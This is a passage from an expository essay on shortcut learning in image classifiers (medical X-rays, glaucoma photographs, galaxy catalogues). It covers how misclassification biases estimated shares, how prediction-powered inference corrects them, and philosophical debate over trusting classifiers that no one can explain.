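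Because these networks had trained on masked images, their success shows that cues exist outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary network uses them. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on full images, which did better on pictures without lungs than on pictures of lungs alone. This suggests that they rely on cues outside the lungs, but some of the drop in performance on lungs alone may come from how unusual those pictures are. A pair of lungs on a black background looks much less like a normal X-ray than an X-ray with the lungs blacked out does. The network's internal numbers for pictures without lungs had an average similarity of 0.90 to those for the full picture, compared with 0.76 for pictures of lungs alone.

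Masking revealed no problem in a second task, detecting glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the eye. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow in its centre, called the cup. As one would hope, the area under the curve was higher when only the disc was visible (0.78) than when a mask or rectangle covered it (0.58 or 0.44, close to guessing).

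The team then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the area under the curve to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A network trained on whole photographs might rely on size less, because cutting out the disc makes its size unusually obvious. But disc size varies between populations, so the network would make more wrong diagnoses at a clinic whose patients differed from those in the training set, and a clinic with similar patients might never notice the error.

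### Adding a disease to an X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and used an image generator to add a chosen disease to a healthy person's X-ray while keeping the rest of the anatomy much the same. Two radiologists judged 800 edited X-rays and found about 93% realistic. For the six diseases the team went on to use, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the images.

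Researchers gave four existing classifiers X-rays from before and after an edit that added a disease. Adding fluid to the lungs should raise the score for fluid without changing the score for a hernia. But in all four classifiers, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

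Part of this may be correct behaviour. The generator often enlarged the heart unprompted, in 35% to 50% of images for most diseases and in 92% of those with added lung fluid. A classifier that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. This explains the hernia scores less well, because the generator did not often add hernias unprompted.

This shortcut would be hard to detect by testing at another hospital. Seriously ill people often have several diseases at once, wherever they live, so a network that responds to general signs of illness will keep much of its accuracy there. It would make its errors on patients who have just one of the diseases.

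Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited NIH X-rays. On NIH images, its area under the curve was 0.901 for lung fluid and 0.746 for pneumonia, compared with 0.766 and 0.678 for an existing network trained only on real X-rays. On PadChest images, the area under the curve for pneumonia was only slightly higher, at 0.675 instead of 0.664. The new network also tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. It had learned this new shortcut, which worked in the opposite direction to the original one, because every edited image contained exactly one added disease.

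### Knees, beer and refried beans

A placebo label is one that should not be predictable from the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used two, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The area under the curve was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*). Some news reports mistook these figures for accuracies of 73% and 63%.

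ZME Science reports that networks could also identify a patient's sex from the same collection with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. This suggests how a network could predict beer drinking from knee images. If men in the study drank more beer than women, or people near one clinic drank more than people near another, a network that recognised sex or clinic would do better than chance. The correlation could then be real even though beer has no visible effect on the knee.

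Correcting for the clinic or the X-ray machine's manufacturer did little good because the networks used other patterns. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging, caution that a network's ability to learn a cue does not prove it uses that cue when trained for another task.

These predictions were implausible, so the problem was obvious from the start. If the label had been plausible, such as whether a patient will need a new knee within five years, researchers could have published an area under the curve of 0.73 as a discovery. The shortcut might then have gone unnoticed until someone tested the network on X-rays from another study.

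### A cue that experts could not see

A cue that people can't see may still be genuine. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot read from an X-ray. The area under the curve for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. Body mass index alone gave 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither explained the networks' performance. The networks could still predict race from images that showed only part of the body or had been heavily filtered.

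An auditor who dismissed every cue that experts can't see would have wrongly rejected this result. So the resident's failure to find disease in X-rays without lungs is only moderate evidence that those images contained nothing relevant. But a cue that is genuine for one question can be a shortcut for another. If a network trained to detect a disease identified race and used it because recorded rates differ between groups, its predictions would partly reflect those rates rather than signs of disease in the patient.

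The finding does not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. Further experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race from characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

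A network may encode information about race or age without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether networks that encode such an attribute more strongly also treat the groups more unequally. If they do, they are probably using the attribute.

### What each check can find

Heat maps are the most convenient check because they need no new images. A common type colours each pixel according to how quickly the score for a label would change if that pixel changed. This gradient is nearly the same as the one a search for adversarial examples follows. Heat maps helped reveal the markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, and a related method, which covers up patches of the image, showed that a network was using pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart.

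Heat maps are much less useful for showing that a classifier is sound. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which heat maps hardly changed after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Such maps may mostly trace the edges in the picture. A map also shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which property of that part mattered. In the glaucoma test, the map correctly highlighted the optic disc, but the network may have been using only the disc's size. Scanner noise covers the whole image, so a map has no particular place to highlight. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a classifier whose maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but whose results were still affected by bias in the collected images.

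Training a network to produce better maps may not help. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised a network when its map emphasised the background more than the lungs, and when it relied too much on shape, texture or brightness. The F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But the test images came from the same COVID-19 collection as the training images, so the result does not show how the network would perform on images from other collections, although this one drew on several hospitals and countries.

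The checks have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from hospital, age or sex alone | A high score that owes little to the image | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Test at a new hospital or camera | Cues tied to the place where people took the images | Cues common to both places, such as signs of general illness |
| Hide the relevant region | Cues elsewhere in the image | Misuse of the right region, such as disc size |
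| Heat map | Visible cues in one spot, such as a marker | Cues spread over the image, or the wrong property in the right spot |
| Edit the image | Whether a particular change alters the answer | Cues nobody thought to edit, and side effects of the edit |
| Placebo label | Collections in which irrelevant labels are predictable | Whether the classifier in use relies on the same cues |

The pneumonia audit is the most convincing because it combined several kinds of evidence. It showed that a network could recognise the hospital, changing only the disease rates changed networks' performance, and the advantage disappeared in Indiana. The beer experiment shows how easily a network can find shortcuts in one collection, but it does not identify which published knee studies are wrong.

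Automated detectors cannot yet replace this work. Cajas and colleagues tested twelve detectors on artificial data whose shortcuts they controlled. Three always reported a shortcut when there was none, and four never reported one even when it was strong, partly because they need information that the artificial data lacked. Requiring seven of the twelve to agree eliminated the false alarms but left weak shortcuts undetected.

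### How a shortcut differs from an adversarial weakness

A shortcut causes errors in unaltered images when the cue and the label no longer occur together, whereas someone has to search for an adversarial example. Shortcut errors are also more regular than adversarial ones, since each adversarial perturbation usually targets one image. A network that treats a portable X-ray as evidence of pneumonia, for example, will overestimate the risk for every patient too ill to leave the ward.

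*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* presents one-pixel errors and the refried beans experiment together as signs that networks lack understanding. The two have a common source, since training favours patterns that help to predict the label, including both shortcuts and the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

Whether a tiny perturbation can reverse a cue is separate from whether the cue is a sign of the disease. A metal token is large and bright, so changing each pixel by four brightness steps would not hide it. It is a robust feature but also a shortcut. A faint texture caused by diseased tissue would be a non-robust feature but a genuine sign. Some cues are both faint and irrelevant, such as the noise of a particular scanner. An attacker could add that noise deliberately, and it would also appear in a hospital's images if the hospital bought that scanner.

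Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, but not from using a metal token. This may be why Han and colleagues' adversarially trained network did no better than an ordinary one on chest X-rays from another collection. Putting all of each hospital's images in either the training set or the test set addresses the token more directly, and the only drawback is a lower test score.

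## What misclassification does to a scientific estimate

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue can still be good enough for some purposes. Astronomers estimating what share of galaxies are spirals don't need every label to be correct, as long as the overall share is accurate. The error in that share depends on how often the classifier misses spirals and how often it labels other galaxies as spirals. Researchers can measure both rates without knowing why the errors occur.

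### From the true share to the observed share

Suppose that a share p of the galaxies in a survey are spirals. The classifier misses a share m of the spirals, and it wrongly calls a share f of the other galaxies "spiral". The share of all galaxies that it calls spiral is then

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

Here (1 − m)p is the spirals that it recognises, and f(1 − p) is the other galaxies that it mistakes for spirals.

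Missed spirals lower a count of spiral galaxies, and other galaxies mislabeled as spirals raise it, so the two errors can cancel. A classifier that mislabels 5% of spirals and 5% of other galaxies is 95% accurate whatever the mix, but its count is correct only if half the galaxies are spirals. If 20% are spirals, it will label 23% as spirals, and if 1% are, it will label 5.9% as spirals.

Anyone who knows m and f can work backwards from the observed share:

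p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists have used the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test missed 13 of 221 infected people and falsely identified 1 of 32 uninfected people as positive. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share infected to 2.4%.

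The estimate's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 3.7 percentage points, so the true share of people infected could be anywhere from about zero to 10%. About four fifths of this uncertainty (measured as variance) arises because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. When most people are uninfected, a small error in that rate changes the estimate a great deal. The formula can also give a share below zero, which is a sign that the error rates do not fit the data.

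### When the errors cancel in a comparison

Scientists often care less about a share than about whether it differs between two groups, such as near and distant galaxies. It is tempting to assume that a classifier's errors affect both groups alike and drop out. If m and f are the same in both, the formula gives

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − m − f)(p₁ − p₂)

If a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, groups with the same true share of positive cases will have the same observed share, but a real difference between them will look smaller than it is. For example, if the classifier misses 10% of positive cases and wrongly labels 5% of negative cases as positive, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5.

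If the error rates differ, the classifier can create a difference where none exists. For two groups with the same true share p,

q₁ − q₂ = (f₁ − f₂)(1 − p) − (m₁ − m₂)p

When two groups have the same true proportion of some class, a classifier will report a false difference between them if its error rates differ between the groups, unless the effects of those differences happen to cancel. Suppose 30% of both near and distant galaxies are spirals, but the classifier misses 10% of the near spirals and 20% of the distant ones, whose arms are harder to see. If it also labels 5% of the non-spirals in each group as spirals, it will report 30.5% spirals among near galaxies and 27.5% among distant ones. An astronomer might conclude that spirals have become more common over time.

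Collecting more images reduces the standard error but not the false difference, so the false difference becomes more convincing.

### The same galaxies with different training

*Systematic biases when using deep neural networks for annotating large catalogs* (Dhar and Shamir, 2022) showed how a classifier's error rates could depend on a galaxy's position in the sky. Dhar and Shamir trained a convolutional network to separate spirals from ellipticals, which are smooth galaxies without arms. Most of their images came from Pan-STARRS, a survey telescope in Hawaii, and covered two regions on opposite sides of the sky. Each training set had 3,000 spirals and 3,000 ellipticals, and each region supplied 8,000 more of each for testing.

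The network classified the same 16,000 test galaxies from region 1, half of them spirals, after each of two training runs. When all the training galaxies came from region 1, it missed 756 spirals and called 150 ellipticals spirals. It therefore counted 8,000 − 756 + 150 = 7,394 spirals, or 46.2% of the test galaxies. When the training ellipticals came from region 2 instead, it missed 408 spirals and called 251 ellipticals spirals, for a count of 7,843, or 49.0%.

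According to Dhar and Shamir, the network had learned the sky background as well as the galaxies' shapes. As with the COVID-19 X-rays from two sources, anything that differs between the two sets of training images can become a shortcut. Here the shortcut could be the number of stars, the weather or the temperature of the camera, but Dhar and Shamir could not tell which.

Such a network would find more spirals in some directions than in others. Cosmologists assume that the universe looks much the same in every direction on the largest scales, so they could mistake this result for a discovery about the universe's structure.

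However, the figure of 7,394 comes from a single training run. Dhar and Shamir repeated the run with mixed regions 100 times, randomly dividing the galaxies into training and test sets each time. On average, the network missed 406 spirals and wrongly added 247. They report no repeats of the run with region 1 alone. They also compare the largest number of misread ellipticals in the repeats, 291, with the 756 misread spirals in the single run, although these are different kinds of error. The gap is still large when only missed spirals are compared, an average of 406 in the repeats against 756 in the single run.

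The other Pan-STARRS runs suggest that the unrepeated one may have been unusual:

| Training spirals | Training ellipticals | Called spiral in region 1 | Called spiral in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | Region 1 | 46.2% | not tested |
| Region 2 | Region 2 | not tested | 49.1% |
| Region 1 | Region 2 | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| Region 2 | Region 1 | 49.1% | 50.9% |

If the network used the background as a shortcut, it should label more galaxies in a region "spiral" when its training spirals came from there, and fewer when its training ellipticals did. Region 2 fits this pattern, with 50.9% labelled spiral in the first case and 48.4% in the second. In Region 1, the share is almost the same under both mixtures and well above 46.2% in each, which does not fit.

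Results on images from another survey, the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, were just as uneven. Swapping the regions that supplied the spirals and the ellipticals lowered one region's share from 54.4% to 42.9%, in the expected direction, but left the other's at about 50%.

The last row of the table best illustrates the formula, because a single network labelled both regions. It missed 6.9% of the spirals in region 1 and 4.3% in region 2, and it mistook 5.1% of the ellipticals for spirals in region 1 and 6.1% in region 2. Half the galaxies in each region were spirals, but the proportion labelled as spirals differed by 1.8 percentage points. In a catalogue with 100,000 galaxies in each direction, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 points.

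Even this comparison depends on labels that another program assigned. Dhar and Shamir took their galaxies from two automatically labelled catalogues and kept those whose labels had a certainty of at least 90%. For the Sloan images, such labels agree with Galaxy Zoo's most reliable volunteer labels about 98% of the time. If 2% of the Pan-STARRS labels were also wrong, 320 galaxies in each test set would be mislabelled, more than the 287 that separate the two regions' totals. But wrong test labels cannot explain the change from 7,394 to 7,843, because counting the network's answers doesn't involve them.

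The training sets were also unusual, since few astronomers would deliberately take all their spirals from one side of the sky and all their ellipticals from the other. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a cue, but not that published catalogues contain this bias.

*Machine learning technique for morphological classification of galaxies from the SDSS* (2022) replies briefly to Dhar and Shamir. The team checked where each type of galaxy lies in their own catalogue of about 316,000 and found that no type was more common in one part of the sky. They did not repeat the experiment with different training sets. They illustrate their answer with a sky map, on which a difference of two percentage points would be hard to see.

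Correcting each region's total would remove the false difference only if the error rates were measured in that region. If an astronomer corrected region 2's total using the last network's error rates from region 1, the formula would give 52.0% spirals, which is further from the correct 50% than the uncorrected 50.9%.

### Correcting a total with a random sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that does not need the two error rates separately. Experts label a random sample of the images, and researchers subtract the experts' average from the classifier's average on that sample. They then subtract this difference from the classifier's average for the whole collection.

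Suppose a classifier calls 46.2% of 100,000 galaxies spirals. Experts check a random 1,000 from the same survey and find that the classifier missed 47 spirals and wrongly added 9. Its average error is (9 − 47)/1,000, or −3.8 points, so the corrected share is 46.2 + 3.8 = 50.0%. The standard error is

√(variance of the errors / n + variance of the classifier's answers / N)

where n is the 1,000 checked galaxies and N the 100,000 others. An error counts as +1 for a false spiral, −1 for a missed one and 0 for a correct label, which gives a variance of 0.055. The variance of the classifier's answers is 0.249. The standard error is therefore about 0.8 points.

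| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 46.2% | 0.2 points | 45.9% to 46.5% |
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 50.0% | 1.6 points | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| Both, with the correction | 50.0% | 0.8 points | 48.5% to 51.5% |

The classifier alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true value. The corrected estimate is about twice as precise as one from the expert labels alone because the experts and the classifier agree on 944 of the 1,000 galaxies, and only the 56 disagreements add much uncertainty. Experts working without the classifier would have to label about 4,400 galaxies to be as precise.

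The method assumes nothing about how the classifier works. A poor classifier makes more errors, so the interval gets wider, but the estimate is still right on average. This is useful when nobody can say why the network gives the labels it does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the correction on Galaxy Zoo labels. To show that more than 20% of the galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled galaxies with the correction and 449 without the classifier. They treated the volunteers' labels as the truth, so the correction cannot remove any bias that the volunteers share. In their other examples, which include protein structure and deforestation in the Amazon, the correction reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. In every example, the interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

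Survey statisticians had long known the method for averages, which they call the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. The newer work extends it to other quantities, such as the slope of a line relating income to age.

### Conditions on the checked sample

The classifier must not have trained on the images used to check it. Song and colleagues showed how much this matters by predicting house prices from income, night-time lights and road length, using 1,000 labelled places for the check and another 1,000 for training. When they trained the model on both groups, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time contained it only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated. When they trained it only on the training group, the intervals contained the true value close to 90%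 of the time.

A small labelled collection therefore has to supply images both for training the model and for making the estimate. In a test on spiral-arm votes, *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) trains the last part of the network Zoobot on 449 galaxies and keeps all of them out of the sample used for the estimate. Researchers can also divide the labelled images into several parts and check each part with a model trained on the others.

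The labelled sample must also be random. Song and colleagues made expensive places 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled, and every method gave biased answers, including the one that didn't use predictions. Astronomers would have a similar problem if volunteers labelled only the galaxies that were difficult for the network. They can still favour difficult galaxies if every galaxy has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They then give a galaxy with a 1% chance ten times the weight of one with a 10% chance.

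With very few labels, the correction can make an estimate worse than using the labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a version that gives the classifier less weight when its answers track the experts' labels poorly, and claimed that it always improves on the labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that this holds only for large samples, because the method estimates the weight from the same few labels and errors in the weight add uncertainty. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.03 with 1,000. The correlation in the galaxy example is about 0.89, so this objection matters mainly for weak classifiers and very small samples.

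### What the correction does not protect

The correction changes the total but not the individual labels. The astronomer with 1,000 checked galaxies knows that about 5% of the other labels are wrong, but not which ones, so the corrected total doesn't help someone choose one of these galaxies to observe with a telescope.

A random sample also gives little information about rare classes. The imaginary lens finder from earlier raises about ten false alarms for every real lens, so in 100,000 images with 10 lenses, it will label about 110 images "lens". A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of the classifier's errors. If it contains none, the correction is zero, and the formula estimates 110 lenses with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 130, even though the true number is 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not rely on this large-sample approximation,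 but with so few lenses these would be very wide.

Medical studies have the same difficulty. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) tested how often a common type of confidence interval contains a classifier's true accuracy. With 50 test images, every serious failure occurred in a dataset where some classes were much more common than others. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) simulated a related method for estimating each class's share and found that the intervals could become unstable when the sample was small and the class was rare.

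A correction can still fail when new data differ from the checked sample, but researchers can allow for some known changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 421,238 labelled images from 2013 to estimate how many images from an underwater camera showed plankton in 2014. The proportion of plankton had changed between the years, so they assumed that the classifier's error rates for plankton and for other matter had stayed the same, and used those rates to adjust the estimate, as in the HIV correction. The corrected interval contained the number found by hand, unlike the uncorrected one. The assumption would fail if the camera had become dirty between the two years.

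*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes general ways to handle a labelled sample whose mix of images differs from that of the unlabelled images, which it says existing versions of the method lack. But reweighting cannot replace labels for a kind of image that nobody has checked. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of garments and will also have to classify pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Under the paper's limits on how much the two kinds of picture could differ, no number of labels for upright pictures was enough to estimate the errors to the required precision, but labelling some of each kind was enough.

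Checking a separate sample for every part of a galaxy catalogue that someone may want to compare can take a lot of work. With 1,000 checked galaxies in each of Dhar and Shamir's regions, the corrected difference between the regions would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, too large to tell a real difference of 1.8 points from chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 4,500 checked galaxies in each region.

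### A count, a search and a diagnosis

An unexplained error does the least harm when the goal is a count. If a random sample shows that the classifier's total is 3.8 points too low, the astronomer can correct it whether the cause is faint arms, background stars or something nobody has thought of. Not knowing the cause does more harm when the errors vary with the thing under study. An astronomer who does not suspect that the network responds to the background will not think to check each part of the sky separately.

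A search for rare objects can tolerate many false alarms, because people check the candidates before using them. In the example with 10 lenses, inspecting all 110 candidates would take a few minutes and remove the 100 false ones. A missed lens is harder to find, because it is among nearly 100,000 rejected images. Losing a few lenses matters little if the aim is to find some good examples, but it matters more if the network tends to reject the most unusual ones, which may be the most interesting, or if someone later uses the catalogue to estimate how common lenses are.

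In a diagnosis, each error affects a particular patient. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a network misses 100 of them and wrongly reports the disease in 100 healthy people. It still reports 1,000 cases, which is the correct total, and a hospital could use that number to plan how many beds it needs. But 100 ill people may go untreated, and 100 healthy people may have tests or treatment they do not need.

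How much a doctor should trust a positive result also depends on how common the disease is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula, which in the symbols used above is

share of positive results that are right = (1 − m)p / ((1 − m)p + f(1 − p))

In the pneumonia audit, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed the disease, compared with 1.2% of those from the other. If a network misclassified 10% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it at both systems, 82% of its positive results would be right at the first and 10% at the second, so a doctor who moved from the first to the second would have to trust a positive result much less.

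A second test can catch some of these errors, as inspection does in a search, but usually only patients with a positive result get one, and those with a false negative may go home. Knowing why a network makes its errors would therefore be more useful in diagnosis than in a count. For instance, if doctors knew that the network relied on the type of X-ray machine, they could re-examine the patients whose images came from the machine it associates with health.

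## Arguments about relying on a classifier no one can explain

An astronomer cannot tell from a corrected total whether to believe the label on a particular galaxy, or whether the network will still work on images from the next telescope. Philosophers disagree about what could justify relying on an unexplained classifier in such cases, and several treat adversarial examples as a test case.

### Noise, real structure and artefacts

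Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, starts from Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks use faint patterns that people cannot see but that help to label new photographs. Pure noise would not help, so the patterns may be real properties of frogs or trucks. Buckner thinks it is too early to conclude this, because they could also be artefacts, regular patterns that arise when an instrument or method interacts with the world.

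The Doppler effect is a familiar example. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away, although the horn doesn't change. A listener unaware of the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn was changing. Understanding the effect makes it possible to work out the train's speed from the change in pitch, and weather radar measures the motion of rain in much the same way.

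Buckner's closest parallel to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the jump before settling down. Adding more waves makes this overshoot narrower but hardly any lower. Engineers can use the overshoot to find when the signal jumped, because it always appears there, but if they use it to measure the signal's height, their answer will be 18% too high.

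An artefact can even predict perfectly, as long as circumstances stay the same. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The jagged pattern in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest. Another avenue of trees with the same flicker could presumably have caused it too. A classifier that relied on an artefact of one camera might similarly fail when the camera changed.

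However, a pattern is not an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in each other's plumage where it looks uniformly dark to us. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact can also depend on what someone wants to know, as with the overshoot.

### Green and grue

Scientists could be cautious and use only patterns that people recognise. Buckner tests this idea against a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date, say 2100, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours after 2100. Goodman found no formal rule to exclude "grue", and concluded that we prefer "green" only because our past practice has entrenched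 it.

A set of training images similarly fits more than one rule. Suppose every patient in a collection who was X-rayed on a portable machine also had cloudy lungs. The rules "cloudy lungs" and "cloudy lungs or a portable machine" would then give every image the same label, and no test on that collection could show which rule a network had learned. The two rules would give different labels for a patient with clear lungs who was X-rayed on a portable machine.

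W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that we prefer "green" because evolution shaped our senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust familiar categories, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless. Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on our innate sense of similarity. Buckner therefore thinks that networks might offer science a different starting point, perhaps a better one for problems our ancestors never faced, such as how proteins fold. He speculates that protein-folding networks may rely on patterns like those behind adversarial examples.

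### What agreement between networks can establish

To tell artefacts from real structure, Buckner would begin with a taxonomy of the patterns that networks use and the design choices that produce them. Early image generators, for example, covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard. Researchers traced it to the spacing of the steps in which the network builds up an image, and could then reduce or remove it. For classifiers, Goh has distinguished two kinds of pattern. Some are collections of weak patterns that are robust together, and others are mixtures of a useful pattern and a useless one. Buckner sees little reason for science to keep the mixtures, because a better pattern is always available.

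He also recommends triangulation, which sociologists use because no single kind of survey is fully trustworthy. They ask the same question in several ways and give more weight to answers that recur. With networks, this would mean training many different designs on the same data and looking for patterns they all find.

Adversarial examples can transfer between networks, which makes agreement between networks weaker evidence that a pattern is real. Suppose a pattern is equally likely to be real or an artefact, and a network picks up 90% of real patterns and 30% of artefacts. If one network finds the pattern, the chance that it is real rises from 50% to 75%. If a second network with independent weaknesses also finds it, the chance rises to 90%. But if the second network picks up 90% of the artefacts that the first one did, its agreement leaves the chance at 75%.

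Actual networks probably lie between these two cases, since different designs often, but not always, give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Agreement between networks can therefore help rule out quirks of a single network, which account for most of the smallest successful perturbations that Crawford and colleagues tested. It cannot rule out an artefact that all such networks produce, or a shortcut in the images they all trained on. Buckner acknowledges that researchers who don't know which design choices produce which patterns won't know what to vary.

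Evidence that doesn't come from the same images or another network would be more useful. For example, a pathologist could run a chemical test on the same tissue. Buckner also suggests checking whether a pattern gives people control over the thing they are studying. Treating his migraines would not have changed the forest. But if chemists could use a pattern in a protein chain to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Astronomers can't intervene on galaxies, so they depend more heavily on independent measurements.

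### Whether a good record is enough

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting networks. He asks what justifies them and argues that none of the familiar answers works.

The most obvious reason to rely on a classifier no one can explain is its record on test images. Duede calls this "brute inductive" evidence and considers it insufficient for two reasons. First, training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use, and nobody can read their internal rules to tell which ones will keep working. Second, extreme cases are much more common in some data than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set may miss many of them.

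The pneumonia audit supports the idea that a good record can mislead, since the network that scored highest at the hospitals that supplied its training images scored lowest in Indiana. Anyone choosing between the networks by their test scores would probably have chosen badly. This is not quite the situation Duede describes, because the networks had different training images.

His argument is weaker when the images already exist. If experts check a random sample of a finished catalogue, odd cases will appear in the sample about as often as in the whole catalogue. Each label is either right or wrong, so a few extreme cases cannot dominate the error rate as a few very large earthquakes can dominate an average. A good record on such a sample therefore justifies a belief about how many of the catalogue's labels are wrong. Duede grants that accuracy is often sufficient when a network takes over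 a well-understood but slow task, such as identifying galaxies.

### The comparison with instruments

Scientists trust many instruments without checking every reading. According to Duede, some rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a tube of gas, an electric field makes that electron free others, and the resulting avalanche produces a measurable charge. Other instruments, in a broad sense that includes computer simulations, rely on theory. A simulation solves equations with approximations that mathematicians understand, and a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand.

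Duede argues that networks belong to neither group. A trained network is a mathematical function, and no physical law connects the world to its output. Anyone can inspect its weights, but they don't contain principles a scientist could use to work out when the function applies and when it fails.

One objection is that scientists have often used instruments they could not explain. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not account for refraction. Alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. Duede replies that in these cases a physical process produced the results whether or not anyone understood it, and that users could rely on an instrument under the conditions in which they had established that it was consistent.

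The careful testing seems to matter more in this reply than the physics. Light from a galaxy also causes the brightness values in a digital image, and those values cause the network's label. If astronomers had mapped the failures of this whole chain as thoroughly as those of a good thermometer, it's hard to see why including a mathematical function should make the chain less trustworthy.

Mapping a classifier's errors is far more difficult than mapping a thermometer's. A thermometer measures one quantity, and if it is right at 20 and 30 degrees, it is unlikely to be badly wrong at 25. A classifier for images of 100 by 100 pixels takes in 10,000 numbers, and correct labels for two similar images do not guarantee a correct label for a third image between them. Adversarial examples show that nearly every photograph an ordinary network labels correctly can be changed very slightly so that the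 network mislabels it. Researchers can still test particular changes, as they did by scanning the same prostate slides on three machines, but these tests cover only the changes someone thought of.

### The comparison with experts

Experts can give reasons for their claims. When a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, the physicist may have to rely on the mathematician's reputation, but according to Duede this is acceptable only because someone has evaluated the proof. Nobody can evaluate a network's reasons in the same way, because even if it had any, its opacity would prevent anyone from examining them. Heat maps do not solve this problem, because scientists still have to infer what the network responds to, which is not how they assess a colleague's argument.

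This account fits people who judge images for a living less well than it fits mathematicians. A radiologist may see at once that a lung looks abnormal and work out the reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not be what led to the diagnosis. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention a "rich debate" about whether human reasoning is less opaque than a network's. If human reasoning is no less opaque, demanding explanations only from machines would be a double standard.

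A better defence of human experts is that we know more about how they fail. People have more trouble with images that are faint, blurred or visible only briefly, and their colleagues can usually predict which cases will be hard. It would be much harder to predict that JPEG compression would change the label on Ford and colleagues' image from "space shuttle" to "submarine". An expert can also say "I can't tell", which the softmax formula does not allow.

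This is a difference of degree. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests with conflicting shapes and textures, two people's errors overlapped well beyond chance, so a second reader will share some of the first one's blind spots. With more testing, we could also learn more about when a network fails. But laboratories keep replacing their networks and have to test each new one, whereas human eyesight changes little from one generation to the next.

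### Trust without inspection

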